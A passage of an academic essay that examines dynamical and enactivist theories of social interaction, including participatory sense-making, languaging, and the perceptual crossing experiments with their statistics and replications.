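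None of these people encoded anything for a partner to decode. Information did pass between them in Shannon's sense, since knowing how one partner's finger was moving reduced an observer's uncertainty about the other's. Oullier and Kelso also describe the partners as exchanging information. These experiments don't count against the descriptive claim, that information measures can describe communication, and they count against the mechanistic claim only as a general account of how people come to act together.

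### When the parts stop adding up

Some dynamical theorists make the stronger claim that the behaviour of such pairs is *interaction-dominant*, meaning that the parts change one another so much that the behaviour is not the sum of separable contributions. Behaviour that is such a sum is called *component-dominant*. Researchers first drew this contrast for processes within one person. *Synchronization and Scaling*, for instance, treats a cognitive system as a set of coupled processes and studies it with the mathematics of oscillators.

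If Anna's behaviour is component-dominant, the time she takes to answer a question is the sum of the times she takes to hear it, choose an answer and start speaking. Background noise that slows her hearing by a fifth of a second should then delay her answer by the same amount, whether the question is easy or hard. If her behaviour is interaction-dominant, the noise also changes how she chooses an answer, so the delay depends on the question, who asked it and how the conversation has gone so far. A varying delay does not prove that her behaviour is interaction-dominant, though, since noise and difficulty might both burden a single component, such as her memory.

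The two views also predict different patterns of variation. Separable parts should each add independent random variation. If the parts continually change one another, variation from moment to moment should be linked to variation over minutes, which researchers look for with statistical tests. Interaction dominance also predicts that when one part is disturbed, the others will compensate.

Coupling alone does not make a system interaction-dominant. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall can fall into step, but each returns to its own rate when someone moves it to another wall. People may differ from clocks in this respect, since partners in the finger experiments did not return to their starting rates after closing their eyes again. Oullier and Kelso modelled this by letting the encounter change each person's own parameters as well as link the two people. An observer would then have to know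 the history of the encounter to predict what either person does alone. This is a step towards interaction dominance, but the two people are still separable parts.

Larger groups behave less like the sum of their parts than pairs do. Zhang and colleagues generalised the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model from two oscillators to many. McKinley, Tognoli and Beetle (2021) used this version to show that coupling to a third oscillator can stabilise an anti-phase pattern in a pair that could not sustain it alone.

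### What a dynamical model explains

Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, examines whether these equations explain the results or only describe them. Philosophers usually treat the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model as a *covering-law explanation*, which deduces an event from a general law and the starting conditions, as astronomers deduce the Moon's position from Newton's laws. But phase difference and movement rate describe the behaviour rather than what produces it, so the law may only summarise what needs explaining. Defenders reply that the law also covers what *would* happen, for example, if someone knocked a finger out of rhythm. Zednik thinks this is not enough, because the equation doesn't specify which systems it applies to. It works for fingers because they behave like coupled oscillators, and whether two people in conversation do so is a separate question.

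Zednik's main point is that other dynamical models explain by describing a mechanism, a set of organised parts whose activity produces the behaviour. One of his examples concerns infants between about seven and twelve months old, who often reach for a toy at place A, where they have found it several times, even when they have just seen someone hide it at place B. Jean Piaget thought they did not yet understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Esther Thelen and her colleagues instead modelled activation rising and falling across the possible places to reach for. The permanent layout of the task, the sight of the toy being hidden and a trace of earlier reaches drive this activation, and the infant reaches for a place when activation there passes a threshold. Zednik counts these three inputs as operations of a mechanism. He makes a similar case for Randall Beer's analysis of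 a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds, in which the parts are the agent's embodied brain and its environment.

These examples help defend dynamical explanation, but they weaken one argument from such explanation to interaction dominance. Thelen's three inputs are separate terms that the model adds together before the activation responds to them. The success of a dynamical model is therefore not in itself evidence that behaviour cannot be divided into parts.

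Computers and dynamical systems also overlap. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a state, made up of the symbols on its tape, the position of its head and the head's internal condition, and its rules determine each next state. In *The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, van Gelder (1992) accepts that it is therefore a dynamical system, but of a distinct kind. It moves in discrete steps, each of which depends on and changes only a few variables, so it is natural to think of it as following instructions. He later reserved the term "dynamical" for systems in which distances between states matter, as the gap between coffee's temperature and the room's affects how fast the coffee cools. In a Turing machine, no symbol is nearer to one symbol than to another in a way that affects what the machine does.

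Port notes that voltages in real computers vary continuously, and that engineers design each circuit to settle into one of two attractors, which stand for 0 and 1, before the next clock tick. A device that decodes messages can therefore be a dynamical system, so calling people dynamical systems does not show that they don't decode messages. Port also concedes that people seem to work step by step on discrete symbols when they do long division, and perhaps when they use some parts of language, and that computational models handle such cases more simply.

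Beer, who builds dynamical models himself, reaches a similar conclusion about the mathematics. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he calls the bare idea of a dynamical system "too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything" and denies that the varied dynamical approaches share a single hypothesis. He instead sketches a more specific framework that combines dynamical ideas with others, including enactivism and the study of animals' nervous systems. On this view, the case against encoding and decoding has to rest on particular models of how people communicate.

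### From rhythm to meaning

Conversation is harder to explain through coordination than finger-wagging is, because a phase difference of 0° is not about anything and cannot be true or false. Two people may move in step while they agree, quarrel or think about different things. Researchers have studied unintended coordination in settings including dancing, conversation and boxing, and boxers who time their movements to each other need not understand each other in any other way.

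People can also exchange messages without coordinating their movements. In *Effects of visual and verbal interaction on unintentional interpersonal coordination*, Richardson, Marsh and Schmidt had pairs solve a puzzle together while swinging pendulums. Their swinging became coordinated when they could see each other, and talking did not strengthen this effect. Pairs who only talked could work on the puzzle together without their pendulums falling into step. The researchers measured only limb movements, so talking may have coordinated other things, such as the timing of speech. Still, swinging in step is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding what someone says.

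A dynamical account of meaning therefore needs more than synchrony. Oullier and Kelso point out that researchers have to discover which variable captures each system's behaviour. For finger movements, it was the phase difference between them. When Anna says "It's cold in here", the variable would have to differ depending on whether she is making a request or a remark. Synchrony need not differ, since her guest could be tapping a foot in time with hers in either case.

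## Can an interaction change what its participants mean?

People coordinate when they point, nod, hesitate and speak, as well as when they walk in step, though walking in step does not settle what either person means. De Jaegher and Di Paolo built their 2007 theory on this broad sense of coordination, which they define as a non-accidental correlation between the behaviour of two or more systems that are coupled, have been coupled before, or are all coupled to something else. People walking on a busy street are no surprise, but if they are all walking the same way, something is probably coordinating them, such as a demonstration.

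De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that coordination between people can affect how they make sense of things. People make sense of things by looking, reaching and talking, so if their movements can become coordinated, their sense-making can too. Each person then understands things differently because of the other, and together they may reach meanings that neither had alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this *participatory sense-making*. They do not think that a given amount of coordination corresponds to a given feeling or meaning. Early researchers linked close synchrony to rapport, but later ones found that moderate synchrony went with the most positive feelings.

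### What counts as a social interaction

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction partly as a "regulated coupling between at least two autonomous agents", in which the agents regulate the coupling itself. People at a crowded bus stop are coupled because they warm each other, but they aren't interacting socially because nobody is regulating the exchange of heat. Two strangers who collide in the street aren't yet interacting socially either, though they start to when one apologises or steadies the other.

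The regulation must also produce an organisation with its own autonomy. This happens when patterns of coordination affect how the encounter continues, and the encounter affects which patterns are likely. For example, a listener's nods encourage a speaker to continue, which gives the listener more opportunities to nod.

Finally, the participants themselves must stay autonomous, although the encounter may widen or narrow what they can do. In couple dancing, the follower agrees to follow but still acts; if she stopped, her partner would be carrying her like a doll. On this definition, a torturer who completely destroys a victim's autonomy is no longer interacting socially with the victim. An employee who loses a job during a conversation can still protest, so that conversation remains social.

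In *Beyond 'Interaction'*, Schönherr and Westra support the aim of making research on social understanding more realistic, but argue that its notion of interaction causes conceptual and methodological confusion. This definition is clearer than most, since it explains why the bus stop doesn't count as interaction. It is still hard to apply, because an observer can time nods more easily than tell whether someone is nodding to regulate the coupling.

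### Stuck in a corridor

To show that an encounter can sustain itself, De Jaegher and Di Paolo chose one that both participants want to end, since a good conversation might last simply because both people enjoy it. Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor step to the same side and still block each other. There are few other moves to make, so both step back the other way and block each other again. Each mirrored step leaves them in each other's way, which prompts another step. The encounter ends when something breaks the symmetry, such as one person inviting the other to go first. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the interaction does not reduce to individual actions or intentions.

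A simple calculation helps to test this. Suppose that each person, when blocked, switches sides with probability s and otherwise stays put. They remain blocked if both switch or both stay, which has probability

s² + (1 − s)².

If both people nearly always switch (s = 0.9), the probability that they remain blocked is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and they need between five and six attempts on average to get past. If one of them instead meets someone who nearly always stays put (s = 0.1), that probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

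Getting stuck in the corridor therefore depends on both people, since the same person gets stuck with one partner and not with another. But whether a pair gets stuck can be calculated from each person's separate habit, so the example doesn't show that the pair's behaviour can't be broken down into what each person contributes. It would come closer to showing this if being stuck changed the habits, say because embarrassment made both people hurry. De Jaegher and Di Paolo do think that encounters change people in this way, but the corridor example doesn't depend on such a change.

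When two people meet in a corridor, the encounter also changes what their actions achieve more than what they mean by them. Each steps aside to let the other past, and they end up in each other's way. Cuffari and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the norms of each person's own aims and the norms of whatever keeps the encounter going.

### Cells and encounters

In *The co-creation of meaningful action*, De Jaegher, Peräkylä and Stevanovic (2016) apply the enactivist definition of autonomy to both living systems and social interactions. The definition requires operational closure and precariousness. When two people in a corridor keep sidestepping into each other's way, their interaction fits the definition, because the sidesteps and the blocked path sustain each other and stop together.

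A cell's processes make the cell's parts, but sidestepping doesn't make the pedestrians, who exist before and after the encounter. An enactivist can answer that the parts of an encounter are its moves, not the people, who become participants only by making those moves. The definition then covers both cases, but it also seems to cover a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises the wax, the burning vapour produces the heat, and neither process lasts without the other.

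Di Paolo also holds that sense-making requires adaptivity, which the encounter in the corridor lacks because it does nothing to prevent its own end. When a conversation falters, its participants may rescue it, but then they are responding, not the conversation itself.

Eros Carvalho raised a related worry. If an encounter is autonomous, it seems to be an agent to which things matter, over and above the people in it. Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2021), in *Letting language be*, reply that participatory sense-making is what individuals do together while they and the encounter are both organising themselves, and not something the interaction does. People can act jointly without any larger agent behind the act, just as an individual agent takes shape through acting and does not have to exist first.

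This reply avoids positing a group mind. But if nothing is good or bad for an encounter, in the way that some things are for a cell, then its "norms" are only the conditions under which it continues, and "autonomy" means less for an encounter than for a cell.

### A pause on a video line

The second case, from Ruhleder and Jordan's *Co-Constructing Non-Mutual Realities* (2001), concerns meaning more directly. The study closely analysed one scattered team's video meetings to see how delays affect the meanings people share. In one exchange, over a link with a short delay, a team member tells a colleague that a presentation was pretty good. After a pause, she adds that it was good if you're into that kind of work, and her colleague replies that someone presumably has to do it.

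According to De Jaegher and Di Paolo, the speaker took the pause as a sign of coming disagreement and weakened her praise. Her colleague may have been just as enthusiastic at first, but then adjusted to the weaker view. On this account, the timing of the exchange helped create its meaning, although neither person intended this. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also say that people often react to such pauses even when they know about the delay.

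The inferential model seems able to explain all of this. Silence is usually evidence of disagreement, so the speaker inferred disagreement, but the delay made that evidence misleading. Her colleague inferred from the qualification that she was lukewarm, and politely went along. Overgaard and Michael (2015) make a general objection of this kind in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*. They argue that claims about the importance of interaction for mindreading tend to be implausible, compatible with existing theories, or not really about interaction. They define mindreading broadly, as the ordinary ability to recognise what other people think, feel and want, whether or not it involves conscious reasoning, so reading disagreement into a silence would count.

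The inference may even have been correct. If the line delays everything by half a second and the speaker waits one second before qualifying her praise, her colleague hears both remarks half a second late. The colleague therefore also hears a one-second gap, and could have agreed during it. If the colleague had started to agree, the two would have talked over each other, as people on slow lines often do. Unless some words were lost, the colleague held back too, perhaps out of habit on a slow line and perhaps because of real doubts.

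A delay also makes it harder to speak of one interaction process. *Co-ordinating Non-mutual Realities*, which compares a music lesson in a single room with one held over video, describes the delay as in effect producing two conversations, with each person responding to the sequence of events at their own end.

The case shows that a conversation can lead people to an opinion that neither set out to convey, which counts against treating conversation as the transfer of finished thoughts. But a follower of Grice can say that the speaker formed a new intention after the pause and then expressed it, so the interaction *caused* a change in what she meant. It would be partly *constitutive* of her meaning only if she had not decided how strong "pretty good" was until she noticed the silence, because her colleague would then have had no earlier opinion to get right. The transcript doesn't show whether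 she had already decided, so it is consistent with both accounts.

### Degrees of participation

De Jaegher and Di Paolo arrange cases like these on a spectrum. At the low end, which includes the pause on the video line, each person makes sense of things individually, and coordination only influences how they do so.

In the middle, one person orients another towards something. The simplest case is pointing to an object that someone has lost. In a subtler example from the philosopher Gregory Currie, Janet and John arrive at their holiday destination, and Janet stands at the open window and takes an appreciative breath, making sure that John notices. John already knows that the air is fresh. Janet wants him to attend to the scene as she does, with pleasure and excitement about the days ahead, which she could hardly put into words. De Jaegher and Di Paolo add that John need not work out her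 intention like a detached observer, because responding to her is already a practical way of understanding her. But he might still respond wrongly and shut the window because he thinks she is cold, so his response has to depend somehow on what she is trying to do.

At the high end, people make sense of something jointly. In a game of charades, for example, a player mimes the film title *Rear Window*. He draws a large square in the air, and his team guess a box and then a picture. He mimes pulling something open, and they guess a cupboard and a wardrobe. He sees that they have understood that it opens, so he pushes outwards instead, leans forward and looks from side to side. Someone says "window", and he points over his shoulder for "rear". The team can use the window gesture again if *A Room with a View* comes up.

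In charades, the players create the gesture's meaning together, since the wrong guesses shape it as much as the mime does. But the mime knew the title from the start, and the team succeeds only by arriving at it. The interaction therefore produces a new signal but not the new message that the constitutive claim about communication requires. Improvising a dish together, which De Jaegher and Di Paolo also mention, would be a better example, because neither cook needs to have a recipe in mind. They don't develop it because everyday cases are hard to unpack, and they rely more on experiments in which two people can find each other only by touch.

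### From coordination to language

The theory has to include language if it is to explain what people mean by their words. Cuffari and colleagues start from Maturana's term *languaging*, which treats language as an activity rather than a system of signs. Maturana separates language from the processes inside an organism. They object that an insult can make someone's blood rush, and that habits people learn together become part of how their bodies work. They agree with him that neither language nor these processes can be reduced to the other, since neurons don't make decisions. They also find his definition of languaging, the coordination of coordinated behaviour, too broad, because such coordination is only an early step in their own account.

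That account begins with people who interact without wanting to cooperate and do not yet recognise each other as persons. At each step, a tension arises and a new form of joint activity resolves it.

1. As in the corridor, people's own aims can conflict with what keeps the encounter going. Neither person can fix this alone, so they have to regulate the encounter jointly. A mother who holds out a toy and waits has not given it until the infant takes it.
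2. Successful joint acts leave behind reusable halves, such as offering and receiving, and people can use one act to adjust another. A Japanese woman might keep hold of her business card, looking at her visitor's free hand, until the visitor takes the card politely with both hands. Maturana's definition of languaging describes this step.
3. Acts can now be suitable or unsuitable, so they have norms. Partners who know each other well develop private norms, but dealing with strangers requires acts that make the expected response plain, such as raising both palms at someone who comes too close.
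4. Acts that demand a particular response allow one person to dominate. The other may resist or leave, so the encounter can last only if they take turns, each recognising that the other also acts independently.
5. Taking turns separates producing an utterance from interpreting it. Speakers want to speak easily, while listeners want clear structure and some idea of when the turn will end. Familiar genres, such as greetings, gossip and lectures, help because both sides know roughly what to expect.
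6. People still misunderstand each other. A speaker who has also been a listener can interpret their own words, change them, and eventually use talk to direct their own behaviour as they would direct someone else's.

Languaging in the full sense is the ability to combine the last step with talking to others. *Linguistic Bodies* (Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher, 2018) adds reported speech. People constantly quote, echo and mock what others have said. In doing so, they make those words their own and also take on something of the other speakers' voices and attitudes. The book calls someone who is always managing both processes a linguistic body.

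The order of the steps is logical, not historical. Some tropical birds, for example, take turns when they sing duets without having gone through the earlier steps. The authors claim only that each form of activity brings its own tension, and that the next form is one way of resolving it. Their account therefore doesn't explain why people developed language and other animals didn't. A second model in the 2014 paper describes how children become linguistic, but they do so by growing up among people who already talk.

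### Understanding an utterance

By the fifth step, a speaker produces an utterance and a listener interprets it. Cuffari and colleagues call the resemblance to the code model misleading, because speaker and listener are temporary roles in a joint activity. Interpreting an utterance means working out what it does, what response it calls for and what it expresses about the speaker. They imagine a dog walker, Sophie, whose colleague pats the dog and tells it in a sing-song voice that Sophie is a terrible dog walker. The dog enjoys the tone and the attention, while Sophie is offended. Both respond to the same sounds, but only Sophie has the history with English and with this colleague that makes them an insult.

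Enactive theorists treat misunderstanding as a constant feature of conversation, unlike noise in engineering, which they see as an occasional disturbance. In their view, people always understand each other only partially, and this is why they keep talking. Sperber and Wilson could accept much of this, since they don't require identical thoughts for communication to succeed either.

De Jaegher and colleagues make a stronger claim, drawing on the sociological study of recorded conversations. They note that utterances often come in pairs, such as a question and its answer, and hold that neither half can be defined without the other, so a question is a question insofar as someone answers it. This goes too far, because an ignored question is still a question, which is why ignoring it is rude.

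Cuffari and colleagues give a better case in their 2021 reply. The gesture researcher Simon Harrison analysed an episode in which a young woman in China visits a friend to give her money as an engagement present. Custom requires the friend to refuse at first and eventually accept. The friend looks away, talks to the person filming and holds up her palm, while the giver swats at her hands and pushes them. The raised palm expresses refusal and physically keeps the money away. Both women know the custom, so each can infer that the refusal is partly ritual. But the custom doesn't determine how long the friend should resist or when a polite refusal becomes a real one, and she may not have decided this herself. If she hasn't, the giver has no settled intention to infer, and the two women determine what the refusal means by struggling over the money.

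### Talking about what is absent

The friends are struggling over money that is in the room. Suppose instead that Anna tells her guest that her landlord died in March. Linguists call the ability to talk about things distant in space or time *displacement*. Displacement is the hard case for enactivists, whose critics asked how anyone could mean something they are not coupled to.

Cuffari and colleagues deny that meaning is the same as coupling, and they answer that the critics confuse where thinking happens with what it is about. Anna speaks here and now, but someone who has grown up with language responds here and now to memories, plans and rules as well as to objects in view. Talking to oneself is especially important because it lets people follow norms that go against their immediate needs. They argue that nobody could go on a diet without language, because a hungry body would otherwise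 have no reason to refuse food. They think abstraction, imagination and reasoning develop from this ability. They also think it is more interesting to ask how people with different experiences manage to make themselves understood.

This explains why absent things can matter to Anna, but it doesn't explain what makes her remark false if the landlord died in April. The norms in the six steps concern whether an act suits the situation and has the right effect, and a false remark can be clear, polite and effective. The six steps give some idea of how the public standards that Hutto and Myin appeal to could arise, but a standard of truth needs something more, such as a practice of checking what people say against records or witnesses.

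*Linguistic Bodies* goes some way towards explaining how a report can be wrong. When people repeat an utterance, they can treat it as an object to examine, accept or dispute, and there is little point in disputing a report that cannot be wrong. Abstract topics may be easier for the theory than absent ones. Two people can check together that seven is a prime number by trying to arrange seven counters in equal rows, but nothing they do together makes it true that the landlord died in March. The book does not give a full account of symbols and grammar, and other researchers have tried to supply part of one by treating symbols as constraints on interaction.

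## What do experiments on touch-only encounters show?

The experiments that De Jaegher and Di Paolo rely on grew out of research with babies. In 1985 the psychologists Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen linked two-month-olds to their mothers through cameras and monitors, so that each saw and heard the other live. They then played the babies recordings of their mothers from earlier in the session. The mothers' faces and voices were as warm as before, but they no longer responded to the babies. The babies soon turned away and showed signs of distress. Murray and Trevarthen took this to suggest that infants are sensitive to *social contingency*, the way another person's behaviour depends on their own.

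The replay had to come after the live session it was recorded from, and by then the babies might have been getting tired anyway. In 1998 Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian tried to repeat the result with babies of a similar age and could not. A year later Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues did find a difference, using equipment that switched from live video to replay and back without a break. Returning to live video helps to separate a reaction to the replay from tiredness. The evidence for two-month-olds is therefore mixed.

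### Two people on a line

Kojima, Froese and colleagues (2017), in *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*, trace the touch experiments, known as *perceptual crossing*, to the double monitors. Perceptual crossing gives adults a similar problem and removes faces and voices. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, seated ten pairs of blindfolded people in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move a point along an invisible line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a loop. When the point overlapped an object, small pins rose under a finger of the person's other hand. All objects were the same width and felt the same. There were three of them:

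- the partner's point;
- a fixed object, which only one of the two people could feel;
- a "shadow", which copied the partner's movements exactly from 50 pixels away.

Suppose Anna's partner is Ben. When Anna touches Ben, both feel it, but when she touches his shadow, only she feels it, and Ben carries on with what he is doing 50 pixels away. Like the recorded mother, the shadow moves as a person does but doesn't respond.

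Participants had three five-minute sessions and clicked whenever they thought they had met their partner. They knew that one object moved, but not that it copied the partner. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, give the results:

| | Partner | Shadow | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
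| Clicks relative to contacts | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were on the partner. But a contact with the shadow was at least as likely to prompt a click as a contact with the partner. The last row shows this by giving each share of clicks divided by the share of contacts. The participants could tell moving things from the fixed object, but not a person from that person's shadow. If they had clicked on anything that moved, without telling the two apart, 52 of every 67 clicks would have been right, or 78%. In fact, 66 of every 89 clicks on moving objects were right, or 74%.

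Participants did well because they met their partners much more often than the shadows. People who touch something on the line tend to reverse direction to feel it again. If Anna and Ben touch, both turn back, touch again and keep oscillating around each other, so the encounter behaves like an attractor in a dynamical system. If Anna touches Ben's shadow, only Anna turns back, and the shadow soon moves away with Ben.

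### Why the first result divided opinion

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued in 2010 that interaction can complement and even replace individual mechanisms of social cognition (how people recognise and understand others). The perceptual-crossing result seemed a clear case of replacement, because the pairs found each other among lookalikes even though the participants couldn't recognise their partners.

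Critics replied that the thing to explain was the participants' judgments, which the interaction had not improved. Michael and Overgaard (2012), in *Interaction and social cognition*, argue that the encounters only provided scaffolding that simplified each person's task. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, accept that there is a problem. The partners spent so much time together that someone clicking at random would also have clicked mostly on the partner.

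Lenay and Stewart tried to show that individuals could learn to recognise these encounters. They replaced the pins with sounds, so that touching one object might play a car horn, another a lorry horn and another a bicycle bell. After each two-minute session, 20 participants had to say which sound belonged to which object. They identified the partner's sound in 65% of first sessions and 85% of fourth sessions. Anyone who had already identified the fixed object would have been right 50% of the time by guessing between the other two.

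Froese and colleagues were not convinced, because a participant could solve this task by noticing which moving object made its sound more often. The experimenters had also supplied the sound labels, so the labels did not arise from the interaction. Froese and colleagues wanted to know whether people could recognise each other from their interaction alone.

### Telling players to cooperate

Froese and colleagues suspected that earlier participants had failed to tell partner from shadow because nobody had asked them to help each other. They recruited 17 pairs, mostly from acquaintances at the University of Tokyo, and told them they were teams in a tournament. Each pair played 15 one-minute trials, using a trackball and a hand-held motor that vibrated on contact. Each player could click once per trial. The team gained a point for a click on the partner and lost one for any other click, but nobody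 learned the scores until the study ended.

The median player clicked on the partner 92% of the time. The best team scored 27 out of a possible 30 and the worst scored −1. To see whether players recognised their partners or just met them often, Froese and colleagues divided clicks by contacts:

| | Partner | Shadow | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 28,996 | 5,046 | 5,621 |
| Clicks | 338 | 33 | 11 |
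| Clicks per contact | 1.17% | 0.65% | 0.20% |

The percentages are small because players made dozens of contacts in a trial but could click only once. Players were nearly twice as likely to click after a contact with the partner as after a contact with the shadow, a difference not found in 2009.

Most of the players' success still came from meeting each other often. Partners accounted for 85% of contacts with moving objects. If players had been unable to tell partner from shadow, about 316 of their 371 clicks on moving objects would have landed on the partner. The actual number was 338, so telling the two apart added about 22 correct clicks.

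Froese and colleagues argue that recognition was a joint achievement. Both players clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 trials, and only one did in 76. But two good players will often succeed in the same trial by chance. Multiplying the two players' success rates within each pair, and adding up the pairs, gives an expected 115 or so joint successes and 108 single ones. The players therefore succeeded together in about 16 more trials than expected by chance.

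Successful partners also tended to click at nearly the same time, most often within two seconds of each other, although neither could feel the other's click. When Froese and colleagues paired clicks from different trials at random, short gaps were less common, so the players were not just responding to the time left on the clock. But partners feel every mutual contact at the same moment, so two people who judged separately, each from their own vibrations, would also tend to decide at about the same time.

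### Taking turns and feeling a presence

Froese and colleagues also measured turn-taking in the ten seconds before each click. Their score is

TT = 4 × C₁ × C₂ / T²,

where T is the number of time steps in those ten seconds, C₁ is the number in which only the first player moved, and C₂ is the number in which only the second did. If each player moves alone for half the time, the score is 1. If each moves alone for a quarter of the time, it is 0.25. The average was 0.23 before joint successes, 0.14 before single successes and 0.11 before wrong clicks. The first figure was significantly higher than the other two, while single successes and wrong clicks did not differ reliably.

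After each trial, players who had clicked rated how clearly they had experienced their partner's presence when they clicked, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). The average was 3.11 for joint successes, in which both players clicked correctly, 2.75 for single successes, in which only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. Players in single successes who clicked correctly thus felt their partner's presence no more clearly than players who clicked on the wrong thing. Froese and colleagues conclude that the experience depended on reciprocal interaction and not on whether the player was right.

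The statistics behind this conclusion have several weaknesses. Participants rated joint successes significantly higher than single successes (p = 0.001), but not significantly higher than wrong clicks (p = 0.072). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the second p-value to about 0.14. The tests also treated 384 ratings by 34 people as independent, although some people rate everything higher than others do.

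One player who illustrates this last problem clicked correctly all 11 times, nine of them in joint successes, but always reported no experience of the partner. Without this player's ratings, the difference between joint successes and wrong clicks becomes significant (p = 0.017, again one-tailed). Dropping a participant after seeing the results risks bias, and Froese and colleagues kept the player in their main analysis. They suggest that this person may have played in a detached way, which would mean that people can take part in a reciprocal encounter without feeling that anyone is there.

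### Do the findings hold up?

The ratings result has held up better than its first statistics would suggest. Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the experiment with ten pairs in Mexico City, who played 20 trials each, and fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between players and pairs. Players reported a clear experience of the partner for 44% of their correct clicks in joint successes, 20% of their other correct clicks and 16% of their wrong clicks. In the model, joint success was associated with clearer experience, but a player's own success made no detectable difference. An earlier study of adolescents, led by Karlijn Hermans with a team that included Froese and two of his co-authors, found the same pattern.

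The 2020 study also tested whether two players could share a single experience. Froese and colleagues distinguish a weak form of "genuine intersubjectivity", in which the interaction shapes two separate experiences, from a strong form, in which the players have one experience between them. Froese and colleagues reasoned that a shared moment should last about three seconds, the duration Varela had proposed for the conscious present, so players who clicked within three seconds of each other should report a clearer sense of the other's presence. Such clicks were more common in joint successes, but the model showed no clear direct link between close timing and clarity. Froese and colleagues call the evidence for the strong form indirect. Even a direct link would not have shown whether the players shared one experience or had two similar ones with the same cause.

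The idea that cooperation lets players recognise each other has less support. In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism*, Zapata-Fonseca, Froese and colleagues (2018) tested ten pairs, each with one autistic and one non-autistic adult. They followed the 2009 procedure and did not mention cooperation to participants. In an average session, participants touched the partner 96 times and the shadow 86 times, so frequency of contact could hardly help them tell the two apart. They nevertheless clicked 9.8 times on the partner and 3.0 times on the shadow. Autistic participants clicked less often overall but distinguished partner from shadow as well as non-autistic participants did.

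This is the reverse of the 2009 result, in which pairs succeeded by meeting often but individuals could not tell partner from shadow. Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues could not explain the difference, and because they tested ten pairs, they describe their study as a source of hypotheses. If the result holds, individuals can recognise a responsive partner without instructions to cooperate and without much help from the attractor.

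### What players say they felt

Froese's rating scale has only four points. In *Dancing together in virtual space*, Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) had 54 people in Germany complete 14 trials and, after each of the last six, write about what they had experienced and done. The researchers sorted the answers into 62 categories and checked that outside coders could apply the categories consistently.

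Some descriptions fit the enactive account well. Four participants compared the encounter to dancing, and one of them called it a "blind dance" in which they led and were led at the same time. Others compared it to hugging, intense eye contact or going for a walk together. Eighteen of the 54 participants described forgetting the equipment in ways like these. Participants also often wrote about waiting to be found and sensing that their partner was looking for them. These last remarks were more common than in the same research group's earlier studies of people who met face to face.

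Participants described doubt far more often than dancing. All but two wrote about being unsure whether they had found their partner, and one wondered whether the interaction was an illusion. The emotions they mentioned most were uncertainty and confusion, which came up twice as often as joy and fun. They also used "I" about ten times as often as "we", though Wagemann and colleagues caution that the use of these words varies between cultures.

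Wagemann and colleagues left the recorded movements and clicks for later analysis, so their article can't show whether the people who felt they were dancing had met their partner or the shadow. They argue that participants distinguished the two, because participants wrote about twelve times as much about the partner as about the shadow. But participants were told to find their partner and help the partner find them, so they would have written mostly about the partner even if they had spent the whole minute with the shadow.

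### Part of recognition, or help with it?

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher distinguish three roles that interaction can play in social cognition. It is *contextual* if changes in it produce changes in the cognition, *enabling* if the cognition couldn't occur without it, and *constitutive* if it is part of the processes that produce the cognition. The experiments support the contextual role and, in this setting, the enabling role, since Anna can't find Ben without touching him, but there is dispute about the constitutive role.

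Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that this classification doesn't clearly separate enabling conditions from constitutive parts. For example, Anna could not recognise Ben without the electricity that powers the equipment, and the electricity is involved in producing her recognition, but nobody would call it part of recognising someone. Herschbach prefers to explain social cognition by mechanisms, in which some things are working parts and others only background conditions.

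Which parts belong to the mechanism depends on what it is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain how the pair find each other, the interaction is one of the parts, because finding each other is something two people do. If it is meant to explain how Anna judges that Ben is there, the interaction may only supply the evidence for her judgment. Overgaard and Michael make the related point that enactivists and their allies sometimes offer a new explanation of how people recognise others' mental states and sometimes say that researchers should be explaining something else. The 2009 experiment is strong evidence about how pairs find each other, but only weak evidence about how individuals judge that someone else is there.

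Some enactivists reply that they never meant to do away with the individual. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say they have called for rethinking individual mechanisms, not discarding them. Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, likewise describe individual abilities and the dynamics of the encounter as entangled. This is reasonable, but a support can also be entangled with what it supports, so the reply does not settle whether the interaction is part of social cognition or only supports it.

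The other reply, from Froese and colleagues, is that the cooperative experiments meet the critics' demand. In them, individuals do recognise their partners, and how clearly they feel the partner's presence depends on what both players do. Deschamps and colleagues add that someone who explains each click separately must treat the close timing of the two clicks as a coincidence. But the critic has a better explanation than coincidence, since both players were responding to the same vibrations. The critic can explain the clearer experiences in the same way. A long, well-coordinated encounter gives both players good evidence, so both are likely to click correctly and feel sure. On this account, joint success indicates a good encounter but does not cause the clearer experience.

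The wrong clicks are harder for enactivists to explain. In 2020, players reported a clear experience of their partner for 14 of the 85 wrong clicks. Some of them may have met the partner earlier in the trial, but it seems that a person can clearly feel someone's presence while touching a shadow or a fixed object. Enactivists can accept this, since they claim only that interaction *sometimes* partly constitutes social cognition. They would then need to show that a real encounter and a convincing false one differ in more than their causes. The ideal test would give two people the same sequence of movements and vibrations, one with a responsive partner and one with a recording that happened to match. A critic would expect the two people to have the same experience. Nobody has run this test, which would be very hard to do because a responsive partner changes what the person does next.

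### What passed between the players
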